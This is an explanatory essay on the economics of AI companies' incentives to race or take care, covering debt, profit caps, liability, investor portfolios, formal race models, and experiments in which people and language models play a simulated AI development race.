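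Jensen and Meckling pointed out that lenders charge more when they expect a borrower to gamble, or forbid it in the loan terms. Shareholders therefore end up paying for much of the risk they are expected to take. They are most tempted to gamble when the company's prospects change after the loan terms are fixed.

### The same hasty release, with a loan or a cap

Debt makes an all-or-nothing company more cautious about the hasty release in the earlier examples, which adds 8 to the company's value but carries a 10% chance of ruin. The table shows the average value of each claim if the company waits and if it rushes. In the rows with a loan, the company owes 50 and nobody has a cap. In the rows with a cap, the company has no debt, its investors can receive at most 100 in total, and a nonprofit gets the rest.

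| Claim | Steady company: waits | Steady company: rushes | All-or-nothing company: waits | All-or-nothing company: rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 97.2 |
| Shares, with a loan | 50 | 52.2 | 95 | 86.2 |
| The loan | 50 | 45 | 5 | 11.0 |
| Investors' shares, with a cap | 100 | 90 | 10 | 15.5 |
| The nonprofit's claim, with a cap | 0 | 7.2 | 90 | 81.7 |

With a loan, the steady company's shareholders accept the release. Ruin would cost them only 50, because the lender would lose the other 50, and they keep the whole gain if the release goes well. The all-or-nothing company's shareholders refuse, because they own nearly all of the prize and a 10% chance of ruin costs them 9.5 on average. They also get little of the gain, because the company usually fails anyway and the 8 then goes to the lender.

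This comparison isn't quite fair evidence that a wide spread makes a company careful, because a promise to repay 50 is worth 50 from the steady company and only 5 from the all-or-nothing company. No sensible lender would lend both the same amount for it. Suppose instead that both companies borrow 5, the most a lender would give the all-or-nothing company for that promise. The steady company then owes 5, and its shares are worth 95. Its shareholders would need a gain of 10.6 to accept a 10% chance of ruin. If haste pays off only when the company succeeds, as seems more accurate for frontier AI, the all-or-nothing company's shareholders also need 10.6 on average, so the spread again makes no difference.

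Shareholders' appetite for risk depends on how much of the company's value belongs to them. An all-or-nothing company can't borrow much, so it raises most of its money by selling shares, and its shareholders bear most of the losses if it fails. This lends some indirect support to the argument for caution, but only while the company has few fixed obligations. Anthropic's computing commitments could come to resemble a very large debt. Unlike a borrower repaying a loan, Anthropic receives computing power in return for each payment. But if demand collapsed and it still had to pay for computing it couldn't use, its shareholders could end up in the same position as those of the company that was worth 40 and owed 50.

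The cap reverses both decisions. The steady company's investors now refuse the gamble at any gain, because they already receive the maximum. The all-or-nothing company's investors now accept it, because the cap has reduced their prize from 1,000 to 100, so a small gain that they would keep even if the company missed the prize matters more by comparison. They would accept a 10% chance of ruin for a gain of 1.3, while uncapped investors would need more than 11.1.

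This result depends heavily on the capped investors receiving the 8 when the company fails. If haste adds to the company's value only when it wins, their average payout falls from 10 to 9 however large the gain is, so they reject haste. A cap can then make investors in an all-or-nothing company extremely cautious, because a bigger prize doesn't increase their payout.

Capped investors still benefit when the company becomes more likely to win. Suppose that rushing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 12%, as long as the release doesn't ruin it. After allowing for the 10% chance of ruin, the company wins in 10.8% of cases. Both kinds of investor accept the risk because their average payout rises by 8%, from 100 to 108 for uncapped investors and from 10 to 10.8 for capped ones. So a cap discourages rushing to make the prize bigger, but not rushing to improve the company's chance of winning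 it.

In the last row of the table, where a capped company may win an enormous prize, the nonprofit has the most to lose. Its claim is worth 90 if the all-or-nothing company waits, nine times as much as the investors' claim, and rushing would reduce it by 8.3. Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, the nonprofit held this kind of claim and also controlled the company. People who expect a large prize to make its owners careful should therefore have expected the nonprofit to be careful, and worried less about the investors. The OpenAI Foundation still has control, but since 2025 it has had a smaller claim on an extreme success, and investors can gain much more from one.

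### Harm too large for the company to pay

A lender chooses to deal with a company and can charge for the risk. An accident victim can do neither, but can end up with a similar claim, worth only as much as the company can pay. The legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person or company is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. Such a company has too little reason to take care, because it loses the same amount whether the harm equals everything it owns or is a hundred times greater.

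Suppose a company worth 100 has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does 10,000 of harm. A precaution that cut the chance to 1% would save the victims 900 on average but the owners only about 9, so the owners wouldn't pay more than 9 for it. A precaution that left the chance at 10% but cut the harm to 1,000 would also save the victims 900 on average, but the owners wouldn't pay anything for it because the smaller accident would still wipe out the company. Owners therefore have some reason to make a catastrophe less likely, but no financial reason to reduce its harm if the company would be ruined anyway.

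A wide spread of returns can make this worse. Suppose someone is owed 50 in damages by each of the two companies, due after the all-or-nothing company has won or failed. The steady company pays in full, but the all-or-nothing company pays only if it won, so the victim receives 5 from it on average. A company that still had good prospects when the damages came due could pay more, because it could sell new shares to raise the money.

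Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, looked for the judgment-proof problem in the AI industry and found "little evidence" of it among the major developers. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and had previously argued that this was the industry's main problem. He asked whether each company could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had little cash but might have been able to raise more.

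Those figures are from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. In 2026, Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash at the company, enough to pay a bill of this size several times over, so Trout's conclusion about such bills is stronger now.

But Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, not as an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. A catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage would cost more than six times Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation at its public offering, and the company's cash would cover about 1.3% of it. Even that valuation overstates what victims could collect, because it reflects expected profits, many of which would vanish if customers left and the best researchers found other jobs. Trout's finding therefore doesn't extend to catastrophes that cost more than a company is worth. The same is true of the technology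 giants, although they could cover much larger losses.

Insurance covers little of the loss that would otherwise fall on others. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Governments may help after a disaster, but a company that expects this help has even less reason to be careful. Courts also struggle with harm that is spread thinly over many people or has no clear cause, so a company might never have to pay for such harm, even if it could easily afford to.

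The prospect of losing future profits, by contrast, can make a company more careful. Trout draws on a 2017 model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a bankrupt company's owners lose its franchise value as well as its current assets. If an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, the company may take even more care than would be best for society. But if weak profits are the most likely cause, it takes less care than the basic judgment-proof model predicts, because spending money on safety makes bankruptcy more likely. This supports the earlier conclusion that a company has the most reason to be cautious when it is doing well.

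Evans and Gilpatric assumed that profits cluster around one likely level. They recognized that a company with a major new product might instead face two likely outcomes, success and failure, much like the all-or-nothing company. In that case, a richer company is not always more careful than a poorer one. Trout thinks the broader lesson about the two causes of bankruptcy still holds.

Suppose the hasty release also does 10,000 of harm to outsiders whenever it ruins the company. That harm is 1,000 on average, more than a hundred times what anyone could hope to gain, so the release is reckless. Yet every figure in the table of claims stays the same, because the shareholders, the lender and the nonprofit already receive nothing when the company is ruined, and a court can't take anything more from them. The steady company's indebted shareholders still accept the release because they gain 2.2 on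 average.

The shareholders who refused the release had reasons unrelated to the harm to outsiders. The shareholders of the all-or-nothing company with a loan would have accepted a sure gain of 56, with the same average harm of 1,000 to outsiders. Legal liability would affect these decisions only if the harm occurred without ruining the company in some other way. A successful lawsuit could then take up to the company's entire value, so a company worth $1.5 trillion would have much more to lose than a small start-up.

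### Shareholders who own the whole market

Some investors own a small piece of almost every public company, usually through an index fund. Some of the harm an AI company does to others therefore falls on these investors too. If a model helps criminals shut down a power grid, the same fund may also own shares in the factories and shops that lose business.

The steady company's shareholders, with their loan, gained 2.2 from a release that costs outsiders 1,000 on average. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every company. It receives 0.022 of the gain and bears 1% of any damage to other companies, so it loses money on the release if more than 0.22% of the total harm falls on them. In a serious attack on infrastructure, their share of the harm would easily exceed that. Shareholders like this fund therefore have a financial reason to oppose some reckless decisions that shareholders with all their money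 in the AI company would accept.

A wide portfolio gives investors a financial reason to avoid harm to others only when that harm lowers share prices. Much suffering barely affects corporate profits, especially when the victims are poor, retired or in countries where the investors own little. An investor might care about those people anyway, but owning a wider portfolio doesn't add to that concern. A catastrophe that threatened the investors' own lives would matter to them whatever they owned.

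Owning the whole market can also strengthen an investor's case for releasing a model early. If a new model makes thousands of other companies more productive, a fund that owns those companies gains from an early release even when the AI company earns little. Such a fund takes account of more of the harm and benefit than an investor who owns only the AI company, and could reasonably favor either an earlier or a later release.

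An investor that owns several competing AI companies has much less interest in which one wins. A fund that owns Anthropic alongside Alphabet and Microsoft gains nothing when one of them merely takes customers from another. If most of the benefit of an early release comes from beating a rival, the fund gains little from it but still faces the risk of an accident. A founder or venture fund with a stake in only one of the companies gains from every customer that company takes from the others.

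## Models of companies racing each other

The argument for caution treats hurrying as a risk to the prize. In a race, waiting is a risk too, because a rival may get there first. Suppose a company that hurries has a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding ruin, while a company that delays faces no risk of ruin but has only a 9% chance of winning. Hurrying is then worth 0.9 × 10%, or 9%, of the prize, the same as delaying. Each option is worth $90 billion if the prize is $1 trillion, and $900 billion if it is $10 trillion.

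The size of the prize doesn't affect whether investors who care only about expected value prefer haste or delay, because a bigger prize increases the loss from ruin and the loss from arriving second by the same proportion. Whatever the prize, they would want haste if delay cut the chance of winning to 8%, but would want delay if it cut the chance only to 9.5%.

### What the losers get

A losing company gets nothing in that calculation, but it may get something in the next table, where haste raises the chance of winning from 10% to 11%. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

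| Winner gets | Loser gets | Value of haste | Value of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 99 | 90 | Haste |
| 2,000 | 0 | 198 | 180 | Haste |
| 1,000 | 200 | 259 | 272 | Delay |
| 2,000 | 400 | 518 | 544 | Delay |
| 4,000 | 200 | 556 | 542 | Haste |

Doubling both the winner's and the loser's payoffs never changes the company's choice between haste and caution. Paying the loser moves the company toward caution, because ruin would destroy that payment too. But if the winner's payoff then grows and the loser's doesn't, the company goes back to preferring haste.

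The returns of all-or-nothing companies may be so spread out partly because these companies are in a winner-take-all race, in which the first to succeed gets nearly the whole prize. To the extent that the race causes the spread, companies with more spread-out returns also have a stronger reason to hurry, which is the opposite of what the argument for caution predicts.

A 2018 forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, derives a general rule for two rivals. A company gains by moving resources from safety to speed if

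(percentage fall in its chance of a safe result) ÷ (percentage rise in its chance of winning) < fraction of value it loses if the rival wins instead

If moving some researchers off safety work lowers the chance of a safe result by 1% and raises the chance of winning by 2%, both relative to their current levels, the left side is one half. The company should then move them if a rival's victory would be worth less than half as much to it as its own. The rule uses only ratios, so the size of the prize again makes no difference. For a fund with equal stakes in two equally careful rivals, the right side is zero, so the fund won't want the researchers moved.

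### Racing to the precipice

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

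A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward that team. With enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and with enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For investors, enmity can measure how unequally the market rewards winners and losers, even if there is no hostility between them. If shares in a losing company would be worth half as much as shares in the winner, enmity is 0.5.

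Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The table applies their formulas to a race in which dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
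|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. Information increases it too, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut safety just enough to stay ahead. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the second team's and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.2, for an average payoff of about 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by undercutting the leader. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would undercut it.

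A larger prize does not change how much risk companies take here if winners and losers benefit in proportion, because multiplying every payoff by the same number does not change their choices. A more unequal division increases enmity, which increases risk.

The forum post objects that a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory in this model, which makes cutting safety look better than it usually is. In practice, a more careful company sometimes wins by luck, and, as one reader replied, a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. These objections weaken the pressure to race but don't remove it. Even the post's own rule, which has no such jump, favors cutting safety when losing is bad enough.

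### Giving part of the prize away

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a promise to the race model. The promise reduces every company's prize by the same factor, which cancels out. But it also narrows the gap between winning and losing, because a company that cares about good causes benefits from the donation whichever company makes it.

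Suppose the winner must donate half the prize, and every company values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Enmity effectively falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the same leader, with its lead of 0.2, raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.64. The commitment to donate makes the prize worth only 80% as much to the leader, but raises its average payoff from 0.40 to 0.51 because it is much more likely to survive to collect the prize.

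Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. It would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so no company would have to commit before its rivals. Companies that later learned who was ahead would rarely want to abandon the clause, although the leader might prefer a weaker version. However, a winner could become powerful enough to break its promise.

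The most doubtful assumption about investors is that they value donations highly. In one typical race between two companies, they would pledge their entire windfall only if they valued donated money at least about 60% as much as money they kept. A founder might value donations that much, but a pension fund probably wouldn't. If investors place no value on donations, the windfall clause has no effect on safety in this model, because it lowers the payoffs from winning and losing by the same proportion.

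A clause could still influence such investors if a losing company kept a profitable business too small to trigger the promise. The clause would then lower only the winner's payoff, which would reduce the gain from cutting corners. A profit cap like OpenAI's would work the same way. If losing companies are worth nothing, though, neither a cap nor a donation narrows the relative gap.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow the race

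*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first appeared December 2025) argues that the severity of a catastrophe need not deter rivals from risking it when it would hurt both of them, whichever one caused it. The rivals in the model are "sovereign agents", with the United States and China as the main example, but the reasoning could apply to companies too.

Suppose the prize is $300 billion, deployment costs $90 billion, and there is a 90% chance that the AI is safe. If it isn't, each rival loses $5 trillion. The loser of the race gets no part of the prize. A rival that deploys first can expect, in billions,

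0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 5,000 − 90 = −320

A company that lets its rival deploy first gets no prize but still suffers any catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.1 × −$5,000 billion, or −$500 billion. Deploying first also carries a large expected loss, but it is $180 billion smaller.

| Cost of a catastrophe to each rival | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result if the other deploys first | Advantage of deploying first |
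|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 5,000 | −320 | −500 | 180 |
| 10,000 | −820 | −1,000 | 180 |

The cost of the catastrophe appears in both results, so it drops out of the comparison. In general, if V is the prize, I the cost of deployment, π the chance that the AI is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival and S the loser's share of the prize, deploying first is better than coming second when

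V > I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

which is $100 billion in the example. For deployment to have a positive expected value, the prize must satisfy a stricter condition:

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)

For any prize between $100 billion and about $656 billion, each rival deploys even though it expects to lose money. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of the catastrophe widens the region, because the upper limit rises to $1,211 billion while the lower one stays at $100 billion.

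A larger prize makes deployment more likely in this model because it is more likely to exceed the lower limit. Dividing the prize more unequally also makes deployment more likely. If the loser gets nothing, a prize of $100 billion is enough to start the race. If the loser gets a quarter, the prize must be at least $200 billion, and if the two share equally, no prize is large enough.

The result depends on comparing deployment with only one alternative, in which the rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of catastrophe. If both held back, each would get zero, which is far better than losing $320 billion or $500 billion. So the conclusion rests on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if a catastrophe would cost more than the advantage of going first. Tan answers that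 their model describes rivals who have not yet started racing.

The cancellation also fails if haste ruins only the company responsible. With a private loss of $5 trillion, deploying first would still be worth −$320 billion, but coming second would be worth zero, so the company would hold back. A company therefore has more reason to be cautious when haste could ruin it alone than when it could destroy its rivals as well. However, limited liability means shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

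Tan's liability proposal would create a private loss of this kind. A company would set aside money before deploying, since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe. The penalty would have to be $10 trillion, twice the cost of the catastrophe to each rival, to raise the lower limit to $1,211 billion, the point at which deployment would benefit the two rivals taken together. No company could set aside that much. A smaller penalty would still raise the limit, by $1 billion for every $9 billion in the example. Guaranteeing the loser about 46% of the prize would work as well as the $10 trillion penalty.

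Rivals may also judge the danger differently. Suppose one company believes that its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and the other's only 80%. It then sees an expected loss of $1 trillion in letting the other deploy first, so the advantage of deploying first rises from $180 billion to $680 billion. In this version, a worse catastrophe gives the company more reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

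### When each company can respond to the other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by letting two companies change speed at any time and react to each other. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger while the more advanced company's capability stays within what that research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap between capability and safety research widens.

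If the risk is low enough, the companies race. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, depending on what each company expects the other to do. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium, even though neither company takes harm to outsiders into account. Unlike in Tan's model, slowing down reduces the danger, and the other company may slow down too.

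Two evenly matched companies do better if both keep pace with safety research than if both race, provided the risk of disaster outweighs the faster profit growth that racing would bring. If racing made profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster, companies would break even at a constant risk of disaster of about 10% a year. A company may still want to race while its rival holds back. The longer it can hide its progress, the more tempting this is, because it can build a bigger lead before the rival responds.

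Multiplying both companies' profits by the same number makes no difference here either. Fudenberg and Koh stress hidden progress, but a larger market reward for a given lead should also make breaking away more tempting, and so restraint harder to sustain.

### How much faster three companies might go

Gan estimates the length and risk of a race among three frontier AI companies, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule described earlier, in which the companies choose a single speed together, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

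Part of the difference comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. A company that alone delays its arrival by a month gives up as much time as it would if all three delayed, but the danger falls by only about a third as much because the other two continue as before.

The other part is the contest for commercial leadership. Under the common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it raises their chance of survival by at least 0.25%, the monthly discount for waiting. A company that slows down alone also becomes less likely to win, which adds another 2.5% to its loss from waiting. Since slowing down alone brings only a third of the safety benefit of a joint delay, the company will wait only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under the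 common rule.

Most of the numbers behind these results are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | Judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe under strict safety regulation | 40% | Judgment by the AI Futures Project |
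| Number of companies | 3 | Example by the AI Futures Project |
| Computing power that racing companies use for capability research | 50% | Assumed |
| Part of the industry's value that goes only to the winner | 50% | Assumed |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every six months | Assumed |
| Cost of waiting | 0.25% a month | Assumed |
| Effect of a one-year lead on the odds of beating a rival | Multiplies them by 2.5 | Fitted so that racing companies choose the 50% above |

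The model therefore takes the 18 months as an input and produces the 69 months as a result. To reach 69 months, the companies cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%, nearly stopping it. They lose nothing by serving customers instead, but their payoff also excludes the revenue from those customers. The common rule also ignores harm to outsiders. So the 69 months is not a forecast of what companies would agree to, or an estimate of the best speed for society.

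The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but the contest accounts for only 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main version. Both shares are averages over the two possible orders of removing the contest and the hazard externality.

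As in the earlier models, multiplying everything the companies might earn by the same number has no effect, but how the earnings are divided matters a great deal. If the share of the industry's value that goes only to the winner falls from 50% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%. If that share rises to 75% instead, the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. Making a head start count for twice as much also raises it to 81%.

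One company can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If one of the three cuts its research to the level in the common rule, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. An investor who persuaded a single company to slow down would therefore make most of the sacrifice for a fairly small gain in safety.

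Gan also finds that open source, in an ideal form, would slow the companies to the same pace as the common rule. Every company would publish its capability findings immediately, so all three would advance together. Each company's research would therefore bring forward both the progress and the danger of the whole industry. A company considering faster research would then weigh the full danger against the full benefit of earlier progress, which is the same comparison used to set the common rule.

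Actual releases are far from that ideal. A company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start, and one that keeps some of its research private can still pull ahead. Foreign rivals can also use published findings, which the model leaves out. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the result doesn't count the harm criminals might do with what the companies publish. The finding is useful mainly for showing how much of the racing comes from the hope of a private lead.

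### When customers pay for safety

In all these races, safety slows a company down. But when the failures are more ordinary, customers may also pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. For example, a travel agency might use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency may lose business or have to pay a penalty.

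The AI company first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can pay for further safety training before they compete for customers. A safer AI model saves them money, so they will pay more for it. The AI company therefore profits from safety even if it never pays for an accident. In this model, moving existing liability from the businesses to the AI company does not change safety, because the company charges higher fees.

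A larger market raises investment in safety. A business with twice as many customers saves about twice as much from the same safety improvement, but the improvement costs the same. The size of the prize doesn't cancel out here because safety costs a fixed sum of money rather than reducing the chance of winning.

Competition can also increase investment in safety. An agency with a more reliable chatbot has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Suppose five businesses sell moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1). When one reduces its accident costs, it gains about 2.3 times as much as the five gain in total, because much of its added profit comes from the other four. The businesses therefore invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profits. In Gan's race, the same desire to take business from rivals makes companies less safe.

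However, more competition doesn't always increase total safety, because it also lowers each business's profits and leaves the business with less to gain from any improvement. The AI company may also invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. If safety work costs $8 million and saves the businesses $12 million, but the company can recover only half of those savings in fees, it won't do the work. A more unequal division of the gains can therefore help, because the AI company invests at least as much in safety, and often more, when it can bargain for a larger share.

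Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only failures that become steadily rarer with more safety training. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers about refunds, but it has little reason to pay for one that is less useful to someone building a weapon, unless an attack would cost the agency money. The model also has only one AI company. Tsoy suggests that adding others would lower fees without changing investment in safety, but that extension doesn't let companies compete to release first.

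## Experiments in which people and language models play an AI race

The race models assume that companies work out their chances correctly and act on them. Two experiments looked at what players actually do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026), pairs of people raced each other for small sums of money. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, played the same game.

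### The rules of the game

Two players each run a company. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. Safe development also costs money, so a player earns 1.4 units more in any round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 units, and tied players get 50 each.

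Only a winner or tied winner can have a setback, which wipes out the prize and everything else the player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 90% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds faces a 30% chance. A loser gets no prize but always keeps the earnings from each round.

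An Unsafe choice can therefore hurt only a player who wins, so the game comes close to testing the argument for caution. In that argument, a wide spread gave risk-neutral investors the most to fear when ruin strikes the likely winners, as it does in this game. Suppose the rival always chooses Safe and the race lasts nine rounds. One Unsafe choice is then enough to win. A second adds 1.4 units to the winner's earnings but also adds to the risk. On average, the winner gains 0.1 units from the second choice if the maximum risk is 10%, loses 6 if it is 60%, and loses 10 if it is 90%. A player who is sure to lose gains the full 1.4 units whatever the maximum risk.

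The rival's choices matter just as much, as the players' average payoffs show.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the 90% setting, a player facing a rival who always chooses Unsafe does much better by choosing Safe once and Unsafe from then on. The player stays half a step behind for the rest of the race and loses, but faces no risk and keeps 16.6 units on average. This strategy works only because the rival's setback hurts nobody else.

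### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. About 44% were South African and 11% Polish. Taking part paid a fixed £2, and the prize of 100 units was worth another £2.

Participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. With a 90% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe 56.4% of the time had about a 51% chance of losing everything. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. In the theoretical version of the game, Unsafe choices fall from 98% to 2% when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%.

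The higher rate at the 10% setting is weak evidence that danger makes people careful. The difference was barely significant, and the researchers added the 10% setting later, with a different mix of participants. South Africans made up 69% of them, compared with 23% at the 60% setting. The difference was no longer significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

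The rival's last move predicted behavior much better. The odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the rival had just done so. This doesn't prove that people were copying their rivals, since both players' choices depended on everything earlier in the race. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict their choices.

The paper's title refers to a tendency to choose Unsafe when behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a 26% fall in the odds of choosing Unsafe. That would fit the earlier conclusion that a company grows careless as its prospects fade. But the effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left each player's first choice out of the regression. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the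 estimates instead link a bigger lead to slightly more Unsafe choices. The results are hard to interpret partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the finding as exploratory, and it needs a new experiment designed to test it.

### What language models did

Pham and colleagues kept the two-player rules, including the payoffs, the prize, the setback and the uncertain ending, but each model played against a copy of itself and no money was at stake. They tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe. The figures for people leave out the first round.

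| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Over the first five rounds, across all settings, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 22% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 responded to the risk more sharply than any other player, choosing Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk (10%) and in almost none at the highest (90%). This is the best policy for two copies that always make the same choice, because both earn slightly more from Unsafe at 10% and far more from Safe at 90%. The choices alone don't show whether Opus 5 reasoned this way.

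The paper's full title says the models show "extreme policies", meaning that most of them kept to a narrow range of behavior, often near one end of the scale, while individual people ranged from almost always Safe to almost always Unsafe at every risk level. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, but three mostly safe patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's games. The description doesn't fit GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was close to the human average and whose games varied so much that about half matched none of the eleven patterns.

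In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 19.7% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33.1% of the time when it was last. This is better evidence than the human data that falling behind leads players to take more risk, because players who often choose Unsafe tend to end up in the lead, which by itself should make Unsafe choices more common among leaders. For GPT-5.4-nano, the gap was only three percentage points.

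Small changes of wording could affect a model's choices more than the level of risk did. Pham and colleagues sometimes added a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe choices by 98 percentage points, while raising the maximum risk from 10% to 90% changed the rate by one point.

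It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The researchers limit their conclusions to the models, prompts and settings they tested. Five of the seven models were small and inexpensive, so more capable ones may well play differently.

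### Whether unequal prizes make people gamble

The prize was 100 units in every two-player race, so neither experiment tests the effect of a wider spread of prizes. Some older experiments on tournaments come closer to doing so. In *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016), 237 people in Copenhagen competed in groups of three for a total of 360 Danish kroner, then about $61. Each person had a score that depended partly on luck, and could pay to raise its average, widen its spread, or both. The researchers explained the choice with a picture of an old cannon. Moving the cannon forward makes every shot land further away, while lengthening its barrel makes both very long and very short shots more likely.

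Every group played under four ways of dividing the money, each with an expected prize of 120 kroner between equal players. The last column shows how much extra spread people bought, on a scale from 0 to 30.

| First, second and third prize | Standard deviation of the prizes | Average spread bought |
|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 170 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 85 | 3.8 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 73 | 4.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 24 | 3.9 |

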